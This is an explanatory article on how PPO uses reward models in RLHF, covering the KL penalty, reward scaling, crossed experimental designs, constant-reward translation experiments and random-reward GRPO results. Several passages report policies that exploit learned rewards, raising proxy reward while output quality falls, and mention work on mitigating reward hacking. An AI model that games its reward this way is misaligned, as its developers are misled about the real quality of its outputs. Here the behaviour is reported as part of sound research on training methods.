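# Reward effects and optimiser effects in PPO for RLHF: what controlled experiments can and cannot show

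## How PPO uses a reward model, and what it means to separate their effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its initial training teaches it to predict the next token of existing text. A likely continuation is not always a good answer, and nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward, then adjusts the model to produce answers with higher reward.

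Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave RLHF much of its present form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used 5,000 human comparisons per task to train a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and human judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time. ChatGPT later made RLHF famous. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of a longer process called post-training. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned preference model with a program that checks the answer or runs a test.

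Early RLHF projects mostly relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed for simulated robots and Atari games and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. When a PPO run improves or damages a language model, the cause may be the reward, the optimiser, the starting model, the evaluation or the software. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed, which is difficult because a standard PPO implementation mixes reward and optimiser in several places.

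### From preferences to a score

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. The result, the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning), is the usual starting point for the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is often the starting point for the reward model too. Developers replace the output layer with one that emits a single number, then train the network on pairs of responses by minimising

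$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a network with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response.

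This loss depends only on differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Their spread is not entirely arbitrary, because it reflects the reward model's confidence, but it varies between reward models depending on the data and training.

The score is also only an estimate of what people want. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, 2024) trained reward models of three sizes on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The models agreed with the human choice on 63 to 69% of held-out pairs. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which they use for training, from a gold reward, which they treat as the truth when evaluating the trained model.

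### One PPO step

Huang and colleagues were reproducing an early OpenAI summarisation project with Pythia, a family of open language models, and they published their code and settings, so their pipeline is a convenient one to follow. Each round starts with 512 prompts. The policy writes a summary of up to 53 tokens for each, and the reward model scores the finished summary at its end token. A frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, computes its own probability for every token in the summary. The reward for token $t$ is then

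$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; r_\phi(x,y)$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response $y$, $s_t$ the text so far (the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$) and $T$ the position of the last token. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the reference. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference gives it 0.25, the log ratio is 0.69, and at Huang and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.05$ that token costs 0.035. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this placement as the usual one, with the score at the end of the response and the penalty spread over its tokens.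 Summed over a response, the rewards come to

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that gives the penalty its name. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is still reliable.

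PPO next estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from the critic, a separate network $V$ that reads the text so far, $s_t$, and predicts the reward still to come. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

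The surprise at one token is $\delta_t$, and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ adds up the surprises from token $t$ onwards with shrinking weights. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the reward received from token $t$ onwards minus the critic's prediction, which is unbiased but noisy. With $\lambda = 0$, the critic's prediction at the next token replaces all later rewards. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Their code then normalises the advantages by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the typical advantage has size 1 whatever the size of the rewards.

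Finally PPO updates the policy, several times over, on the same batch. Writing $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that wrote the responses, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the ratio of new to old probability, and $\tilde{A}_t$ for the normalised advantage, each update raises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \tilde{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_t\right)\right]$$

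The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the updates push the probability up until it passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, they push it down until it falls below 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the updates still push it back, however far it has moved.

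At the first update of a round, the ratio is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. Huang and colleagues had to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, to make this true in practice. They take four passes over each batch, so clipping can act on the last three. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps as the common range. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that clipping was active less than 5% of the time in its RLHF runs, though rare clipping can still bias the update. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that arrived. The program then discards the batch and samples a new one. A million responses make roughly 1,950 such rounds.

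Several simpler or related algorithms appear in the experiments that probe PPO. REINFORCE treats the whole response as a single action and follows the gradient

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the running average of past rewards. It has no clipping and needs no critic. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. Its advantage for response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

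$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score, and $\bar r$ and $\text{sd}(r)$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that GRPO does without the critic, a network that is typically as large as the policy. GRPO also removes the KL penalty from the reward and subtracts it in the loss, after the advantage has been computed. In a made-up example, four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores from the best one, which gives an advantage of $6 - 2 = 4$. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four and divides by their standard deviation, which gives $(6 - 3)/1.87 = 1.6$. Multiplying all the scores by four raises RLOO's advantage to 16 but leaves GRPO's at 1.6.

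### Where reward and optimiser overlap

In the arithmetic above, $\beta$ is part of the reward, even though papers list it among PPO's hyperparameters and it restrains training as an optimiser setting might. Retuning $\beta$ therefore changes the quantity that PPO maximises, even if the reward model stays the same. Replacing PPO with GRPO moves the KL penalty out of the reward, so that swap changes more than how advantages are estimated. The KL penalty also differs from clipping. It measures distance from the same frozen reference throughout the run (unless someone deliberately resets it), whereas clipping limits movement away from the policy at the start of each round.

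Normalisation is another point where the reward model and PPO interact. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to mean 0 and variance 1 before PPO training, and other teams normalise scores during training to stabilise it. Huang and colleagues also tried dividing the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. This seemingly minor change produced models that wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, although at matched length they did about as well.

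Many teams initialise the critic from the reward model, so any oddity in the reward model affects the advantage estimates as well as the score. This could matter because reward models like those of Huang and colleagues are trained on the end token only, and their untrained outputs at nearly every earlier token are negative. A critic copied from such a model starts with those values as its predictions. It is unsettled whether initialising the critic this way helps. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, reports that it worked much better than starting from the SFT model, measured by the proxy reward. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that the two initialisations converged to similar results, and that training the critic in advance did more for stability. In either case, if an experiment swaps the reward model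 and the critic's starting weights change with it, the experiment has also changed part of the optimiser.

### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

The overlap has one consequence exact enough to derive. Write $k_t$ for the log ratio in the KL penalty at token $t$, and suppose someone multiplies all the reward model's scores by a positive number $c$ while leaving $\beta$ alone. The reward becomes

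$$-\beta k_t + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\, c\, r_\phi = c\left(-\frac{\beta}{c}\, k_t + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\, r_\phi\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the reward PPO would have received from the original scores with a KL coefficient of $\beta/c$, so the new reward at every token is $c$ times that reward. If the critic's predictions are also $c$ times as large, so are every $\delta_t$ and $\hat{A}_t$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the advantages cancels the $c$. The updates are then identical, so the next batch of samples is too, and so on through the run. With normalised advantages, multiplying the scores by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by $c$.

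If reward model B's scores are exactly four times reward model A's, the two models rank every pair of responses identically, but PPO runs that use them with the same $\beta$ will differ. For example, suppose A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and B's have a standard deviation of 4. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response whose log ratios add up to 20 receives a penalty of 1.0 in both runs, which is one standard deviation of A's scores but a quarter of a standard deviation of B's. The run with B therefore behaves like a run with A at $\beta = 0.0125$ and drifts further from the SFT model. If it collapses, an experimenter may well blame the quality of B's rankings, even though they are the same as A's. Setting $\beta$ to 0.2 for B would have made the runs the same.

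Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the ideal result points the same way. For a given reward and coefficient, the policy with the highest penalised reward is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward responses, with PPO as one way to approximate the result. The reward and $\beta$ affect this target policy only through the ratio $r/\beta$, whatever the optimiser. The derivation for PPO also covers how training moves the policy towards the target.

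This identity rests on assumptions that real code often breaks. The critic must rescale with the reward. A critic copied from the reward model starts at the right scale, but one with a randomly initialised output layer has to learn it. The normalisation must act on advantages or on total rewards. If the code normalises the raw scores before subtracting the penalty, as Ziegler and colleagues did, $c$ disappears and A and B give the same run at the same $\beta$. Constants measured in units of reward also break the equivalence. Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacks an end token, and they clip the critic's updates at a fixed 0.2, which is a much tighter limit when the scores are four times as large. The identity does not hold for GRPO, which normalises the scores within each group and applies $\beta$ afterwards, so in its basic form rescaling the scores changes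 nothing. The same $\beta$ therefore has a different meaning in PPO and GRPO.

The coefficients used in practice are mostly consistent with the identity. *AlpacaFarm* chose $\beta = 0.02$ for PPO with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, and notes that suitable values depend on the scale of the reward and on when training stops. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), whose reward was a negative mean squared error of large magnitude, used coefficients up to 500. Zheng and colleagues found a weight of 0.05 critical to stability, but noted that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen little effect from the penalty. We can't tell which team penalised drift more without knowing the spread of each team's reward scores. The same problem appears in a milder form within a single project. Huang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although their reward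 models' scores had standard deviations of about 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 respectively. Relative to the spread of scores, the penalty was about 40% heavier for the middle model than for the largest.

A mismatch in reward scale may not always affect the outcome. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that PPO was quite robust to very different output ranges among its reward models. This is consistent with the algebra, since the outcomes may have been insensitive to $\beta$ over the range involved. The same project lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 for its largest reward models and linked the benefit to better reward models being harder to exploit. A narrower spread of scores would also call for a lower $\beta$, so distinguishing the two explanations requires the standard deviations of the reward models' scores.

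Matching $r/\beta$ also does not guarantee the same outcome when training procedures differ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines resetting the reference model to the current policy during training. In the limit, $k$ rounds with resets have the same optimum as a single round with the coefficient $\beta/k$. In experiments, the two procedures reached matching proxy rewards, but the resets achieved a significantly higher true reward.

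### Reward effects, optimiser effects and interaction

A reward effect is the change in an outcome when an experimenter replaces the reward and keeps the optimiser. An optimiser effect is the change when the experimenter replaces the optimiser and keeps the reward. In a crossed design, the experimenter runs every chosen reward with every chosen optimiser, and can then measure how much the effect of replacing one depends on the choice of the other. This dependence is called the interaction.

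The numbers in this table are invented. Each one represents the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed competitor's.

| Invented example | PPO | RLOO | Optimiser effect (RLOO − PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| Gold reward | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Reward effect (gold − learned) | +12 | +6 | Interaction: −6 |

The optimiser's share of the 12-point gap between the learned reward with PPO and the gold reward with RLOO depends on which factor changes first. Changing the optimiser first accounts for 6 points and then changing the reward accounts for the other 6, so the optimiser's share is half. Changing the reward first accounts for all 12 points, so the optimiser's share is zero. Both calculations are correct, and averaging them gives a quarter, but that average is a convention for dividing up the interaction. A different alternative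 optimiser or second reward would also give a different fraction. The finding is therefore the set of scores for all four combinations of reward and optimiser, rather than a single figure for the optimiser's share.

The table also doesn't show what causes this pattern. PPO might be worse than RLOO only when the reward has errors to exploit. Or 66 might be the most this starting model can achieve, in which case both optimisers reached that limit with the gold reward, hiding a difference between them. Deciding between these explanations takes further evidence, such as results on harder prompts or with a stronger starting model.

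Measuring an interaction also takes many runs. Suppose results have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and each cell has four runs. The standard error is then 1.5 points for a cell's average, about 2.1 for the difference between two cells, and 3 for the interaction. Even with sixteen training runs, the invented interaction of −6 would be only two standard errors from zero.

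Most published comparisons test different optimisers under a single reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues trained PPO and RLOO against the same learned reward model and had GPT-4 judge the results. On Reddit summaries, RLOO with four samples per prompt had a win rate of 77.9%, compared with 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset, the win rates were 43.7% for RLOO and 29.2% for PPO when training started from Pythia, and 64.1% and 32.0% when it started from Llama. These are large optimiser effects, but they were measured under particular learned rewards and don't show whether RLOO would keep its lead under a better one. RLOO's lead on dialogue was 14.5 points with Pythia and 32.1 with Llama, but this difference can't be attributed to the starting model alone, because each reward model was initialised from the corresponding SFT model and so changed too.

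Ziegler and colleagues isolated the optimiser's effect more cleanly in one small case. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward and estimated the ideal policy's reward by sampling from the reference model and reweighting with the formula above. After 2 million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below the ideal policy's at the same KL divergence, and more training closed most of the gap. Since the reward was fixed and known exactly, the shortfall came from the optimisation. The method works only near the reference model, because the samples it needs become too rare further away.

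### Which outcome needs explaining

An effect has to be defined for a particular outcome, and the best-known disagreements about PPO involve at least four outcomes: the final quality of the responses, the reward gained in training, the rate of failed runs, and sensitivity to settings.

Reward can rise while quality falls. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned a higher penalised reward than the others. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries had no spaces between words. PPO had succeeded as an optimiser, so the 1-billion-parameter reward model is a likely cause of the poor summaries. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, against 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models. But the policy, the critic and the reward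 model all changed size together, so the comparison across sizes can't show that the reward model was responsible.

A comparison should report the failure rate as well as the average, because the average can hide it. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's objective without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The unclipped version averaged −0.39, against 0.82 with clipping. They attribute the negative average to a single task, on which the unclipped version did far worse than random. From the two averages alone, a reader might conclude that it was worse on every task. The ranking of algorithms can also depend on when reward is measured. On 49 Atari games, PPO beat ACER, another algorithm, by 30 games to 18 on average reward over all of training, which favours fast learning. It lost by 19 to 28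 on reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects the quality of the final policy.

Sensitivity has to be measured across a set of runs. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target. This makes runs comparable at equal drift but gives each one a different penalised reward. Measured sensitivity also depends on the range of settings tried. On the robot tasks, clipping scored between 0.70 and 0.82 across a threefold range of $\varepsilon$, and a fixed penalty for moving away from the previous policy scored between 0.62 and 0.72 across a 33-fold range of its coefficient. Clipping had the higher best score, but these spreads can't show which method is easier to tune. In RLHF,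 the identity implies that a sweep over $\beta$ with reward models A and B would find the same curve shifted by a factor of four. Someone who used A's best coefficient with B could therefore easily mistake the resulting failure for fragility in PPO.

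## A constant reward in machine translation, and the failed replication

A direct way to measure what a reward contributes is to replace it with one that carries no information and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) ran this test on a German-to-English translation model in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They used REINFORCE rather than PPO. Their reward came from BLEU, a score for how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation, and they used no learned reward model.

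They first trained the model on human translations in the usual way. During reinforcement learning, they scored each sampled token by completing the sentence 20 times and averaging the BLEU of the results. They tuned the learning rate and a baseline on a development set, and stopped training once development BLEU had not improved for ten evaluations. On a separate test set, BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the experiment with a constant reward of 1, and BLEU rose to 30.72, a gain of 0.41 points compared with 0.42 in the first experiment.

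Even the constant-reward run depended slightly on translation quality, because development BLEU determined when training ended. That probably can't explain the whole match, but it matters when the gain is under half a point.

### The peakiness effect

Choshen and colleagues' explanation is that, when rewards are positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever the model samples, in proportion to the reward. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so those tokens gain probability even if less likely ones are better. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and cite earlier evidence that making a text generator's distribution peakier can by itself improve its measured quality.

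They demonstrated the effect in a simulation that reduced the translation model to a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real model. They gave every token a reward of 1 and took one REINFORCE step from each of 10,000 starting distributions. The average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. Updates were far more likely to raise the combined probability of the ten most probable tokens than to lower it.

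A second simulation used an informative reward: 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, so the policy became almost deterministic. But the correct token reached first place in that time only if it had started second. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. These conditions were favourable because the reward was noiseless and the learning rate was far above those common in translation.

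The full-scale model behaved similarly. Training with the BLEU reward reduced average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. More reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change in the other top ranks. The constant reward produced a similar pattern. These results are consistent with peakiness causing the BLEU gain, but Choshen and colleagues didn't vary peakiness independently of training, so the causal claim remained a conjecture.

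### The replication

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In the in-domain setting, the model was first trained on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, and then trained further on the same data with REINFORCE. In the cross-domain setting, the model was first trained on the much larger WMT15 collection, so it had more to learn when REINFORCE training began on IWSLT14. The reward was the BLEU score of one sampled translation. Other variants rescaled this reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 within each batch, or subtracted a running average of past rewards. They also tested minimum risk training (MRT), which compares several sampled translations of the same sentence. The scores below are test BLEU, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

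| Training | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |

Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that the constant reward lowered cross-domain scores under the settings used for the other variants. The table nevertheless shows exactly the pretrained score, with no variation between seeds. Probably no later checkpoint beat the starting model on the development set, so they scored the starting model. Lowering the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5 reduced the deterioration, but the average gain was only 0.09 BLEU. Self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations without a reward, gained about 0.1 BLEU at the lower rate. Exposure to new sentences therefore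 can't explain the gains of two points or more from the BLEU reward.

Peakiness can't explain them either. In the cross-domain runs at the higher learning rate, the constant reward increased the probability of the most likely token by 115%, compared with 89% for the BLEU reward. But the average probability of the reference token fell by 0.12 with the constant reward and rose by about 0.10 with the BLEU reward.

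Researchers now discuss the same question for modern language models under the name distribution sharpening. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) sets out the dispute over whether reinforcement learning does more than make a model's already likely outputs more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that sharpening helps when a model's confidence tracks correctness and reinforces errors when it doesn't. That would explain why peakiness could help a model on familiar text but fail on a new domain.

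### What each side can still claim

The two teams also disagree about a second test, which is arguably more revealing. Any reward can be split into its average and the deviations from that average:

$$r = \bar{r} + (r - \bar{r})$$

The constant-reward control keeps the average reward but removes the differences from it, which hold all the information about which translations are better. Subtracting the average leaves only those differences. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the expected reward was zero, their translation model stopped learning, which they took as a sign that the reward's information was not responsible for the gains. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average, the cross-domain gain rose from 2.27 to 4.18 points, so in their experiments the differences worked better without the average.

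Differences between the systems may account for some of the discrepancy in results. Choshen and colleagues used a larger model than Kiegeland and Kreutzer, a different way of computing the reward and a nominal learning rate of 0.005. They also reused the pretraining data for reinforcement learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer acknowledge that gains over a strong model disappear when the feedback adds little new information, and they connect this to the earlier failures. But their own in-domain runs also reused the pretraining data, and subtracting the average reward still helped slightly.

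The original result therefore still holds for the system that produced it. The replication also doesn't fully exclude an in-domain benefit from peakiness, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer never observed strong in-domain sharpening without an informative reward. In-domain, the constant reward raised the top token's probability by only 1%, compared with 25% for the BLEU reward. They did show that sharpening isn't sufficient for a gain, and that the reward matters a great deal when the model has something to learn from it.

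Later translation work supports their finding about the reward. In *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained with the same algorithm on different metrics. Training on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, gave a BLEURT score of 62.3 and a BLEU score of 29.5, while training on BLEU gave 58.6 and 32.1 respectively. They chose each checkpoint by its training metric, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but an effect independent of the reward would not produce this pattern.

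Choshen and colleagues' concern about exploration has held up better. In a 2022 follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues cut the output vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000. Gains from MRT, mixed with ordinary supervised training, rose from 0.2–0.6 BLEU to 0.8–1.6. But the small-vocabulary models started from lower scores, so they had more room to improve, and they still finished below the large-vocabulary models' starting scores.

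### A control may need its own tuning

The learning-rate result matters for every experiment that swaps rewards, because a learning rate that suits the BLEU reward can damage a model trained with a constant one. A larger step adds noise under both rewards, but it adds progress only when the reward is informative. The gap between the two runs can therefore include this damage as well as the benefit of the information.

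Reducing the constant from 1 to, say, 0.3 wouldn't necessarily help. Both teams used Adam, an update rule that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This largely cancels the change of scale and can turn small random gradients into steps of ordinary size.

Whether to retune depends on what the control is for. Keeping the settings fixed shows the effect of swapping the reward in an existing recipe. Tuning each run separately shows how much of the best achievable gain requires an informative reward, which is closer to what Choshen and colleagues wanted to know. However, choosing a learning rate by development BLEU gives the control some of the information that the experiment was meant to remove. A fair comparison would allow both rewards the same number of tuning attempts and also report the results with shared settings.

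### The same constant under other optimisers

A constant reward is also a different intervention under each optimiser. For REINFORCE without a baseline, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Individual updates are not zero, however. Suppose a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and takes a step of size 1 on the underlying scores. Four times in five it samples the favourite, whose probability rises to 0.86. Otherwise it samples the other token, and the favourite falls to 0.45. The changes to the scores average exactly zero, but average entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

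In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this tendency to reinforce whatever was sampled "committal" behaviour. They studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a relative of REINFORCE and a baseline of −1, which made every adjusted reward positive. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% across three increasing step sizes. If the reward is constant, subtracting a running average instead would remove the effect, because the average soon equals the constant and the updates vanish.

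With a constant reward, RLOO and GRPO don't change the policy. If every response in a group scores 1, subtracting the average of the other responses (RLOO) or of the whole group (GRPO) leaves 0. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the zero gradient for GRPO. GRPO's separate KL term doesn't change this, because its gradient is also zero while the policy equals the reference model. The same problem occurs in ordinary training when a prompt's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) describes a GRPO variant that discards such prompts because they provide no training signal. A constant reward is therefore useless as a test of GRPO, and later experimenters used random rewards instead.

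PPO with a critic is more complicated. What follows is a derivation, not a reported result. Suppose every response earns $c$, and write the critic's prediction as $V(s_t) = c + e_t$, where $e_t$ is its error. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantage formula reduces to

$$\hat{A}_t = -e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} e_{t+l}$$

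The constant cancels, leaving only the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, the setting in *AlpacaFarm*, the advantage is $-e_t$. This error depends on the text before the token, not on the token itself, so it adds noise without favouring any token on average. At $\lambda = 0.95$, which Huang and colleagues used, the advantage also includes later errors, which depend on the token the policy chose, so the policy drifts towards text that the critic overrates.

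Normalising the advantages keeps these errors influential. If the critic learns and its errors shrink a hundredfold, the raw advantages shrink with them, but dividing by their standard deviation restores them to a typical size of 1. Huang and colleagues' code adds $10^{-8}$ to the variance before dividing, so the amplification fades only once the standard deviation falls to about 0.0001. As the policy drifts, the KL penalty begins to pull it back towards the reference model, which is the best possible policy under a constant reward. A PPO run with a constant reward would show how far the critic's errors can move the policy despite the KL penalty.

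Two experiments with real rewards support parts of this derivation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a model on 1,460 maths problems with a verifiable reward, using a PPO variant with a different clipping rule. As the model learned to solve nearly all the problems, its reward became almost constant, and normalisation inflated the small advantages that remained. Removing normalisation left training reward about the same and improved results on a separate maths competition.

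Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO with a critic copied from a reward model. The critic's predictions were too low early in each response, which inflated the advantages of early tokens. The model's answers became much shorter, although the answer checker that supplied the reward had no evident bias about length. Training the critic in advance and changing how it learned together raised the competition score from 5.6 to 49.0, so the critic's starting point accounts for only part of the gain.

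## Random rewards with clipping switched on and off

Unlike a constant reward, a random one can test GRPO. If a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, scores within a group differ, so GRPO updates the policy. But the differences carry no information about which responses are better, so any systematic change in the model must come from something other than the reward.

Every policy has the same expected reward under the coin flip, 0.5, so no change to the policy can raise it. The true policy gradient is therefore zero:

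$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

The middle step holds because the reward is independent of the response, and the last average is zero for any policy. GRPO's normalisation does not change this result. If 8 of 16 responses earn a 1, those 8 get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, and each response is equally likely to be in either group. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the advantages are symmetric around zero for any group size when a fair coin sets the rewards.

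Individual updates still change the policy, so accuracy can rise or fall in a single run. Averaged over many seeds, accuracy should stay roughly flat if the steps are small, but it might fall if they are large, because random changes to a well-trained model probably hurt accuracy more than they help.

### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They changed the rule that gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 and kept the other training settings fixed. They used no KL penalty, partly because it would have complicated the analysis. The table gives the gains in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, after 300 training steps. The starting accuracy was 49.4%.

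| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |

Only the random reward is independent of what the model writes. The format reward teaches the model to present its answer properly. The incorrect reward favours wrong majority answers, which may be close to the right ones or follow from mostly sound reasoning. It also required a different training set, made up of questions on which the majority vote was wrong.

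With GRPO and this starting model, replacing the correct reward with a random one therefore lowered the score by 7.7 points. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, however. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, co-author Nathan Lambert gave earlier figures that reverse the order of the random and format rewards, with gains of 15.8 points for the random reward and 19.8 for the format reward.

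Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities other than 0.5. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, each run fluctuated for a while but eventually gained 15 to 20 points. The gain at 0.001 is surprising because only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded response, or roughly one of the 64 prompts in each batch. Normalisation lets that one group affect the update by giving the rewarded response an advantage of 3.9 and the other fifteen −0.26 each.

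The gains depended heavily on the test and the model. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate all the models in the experiment, the correct reward produced clearly the largest gain, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues also trained eight models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes harmed them, although correct rewards improved the OLMo models. The effect of swapping the reward therefore depends on the starting model as well as the optimiser.

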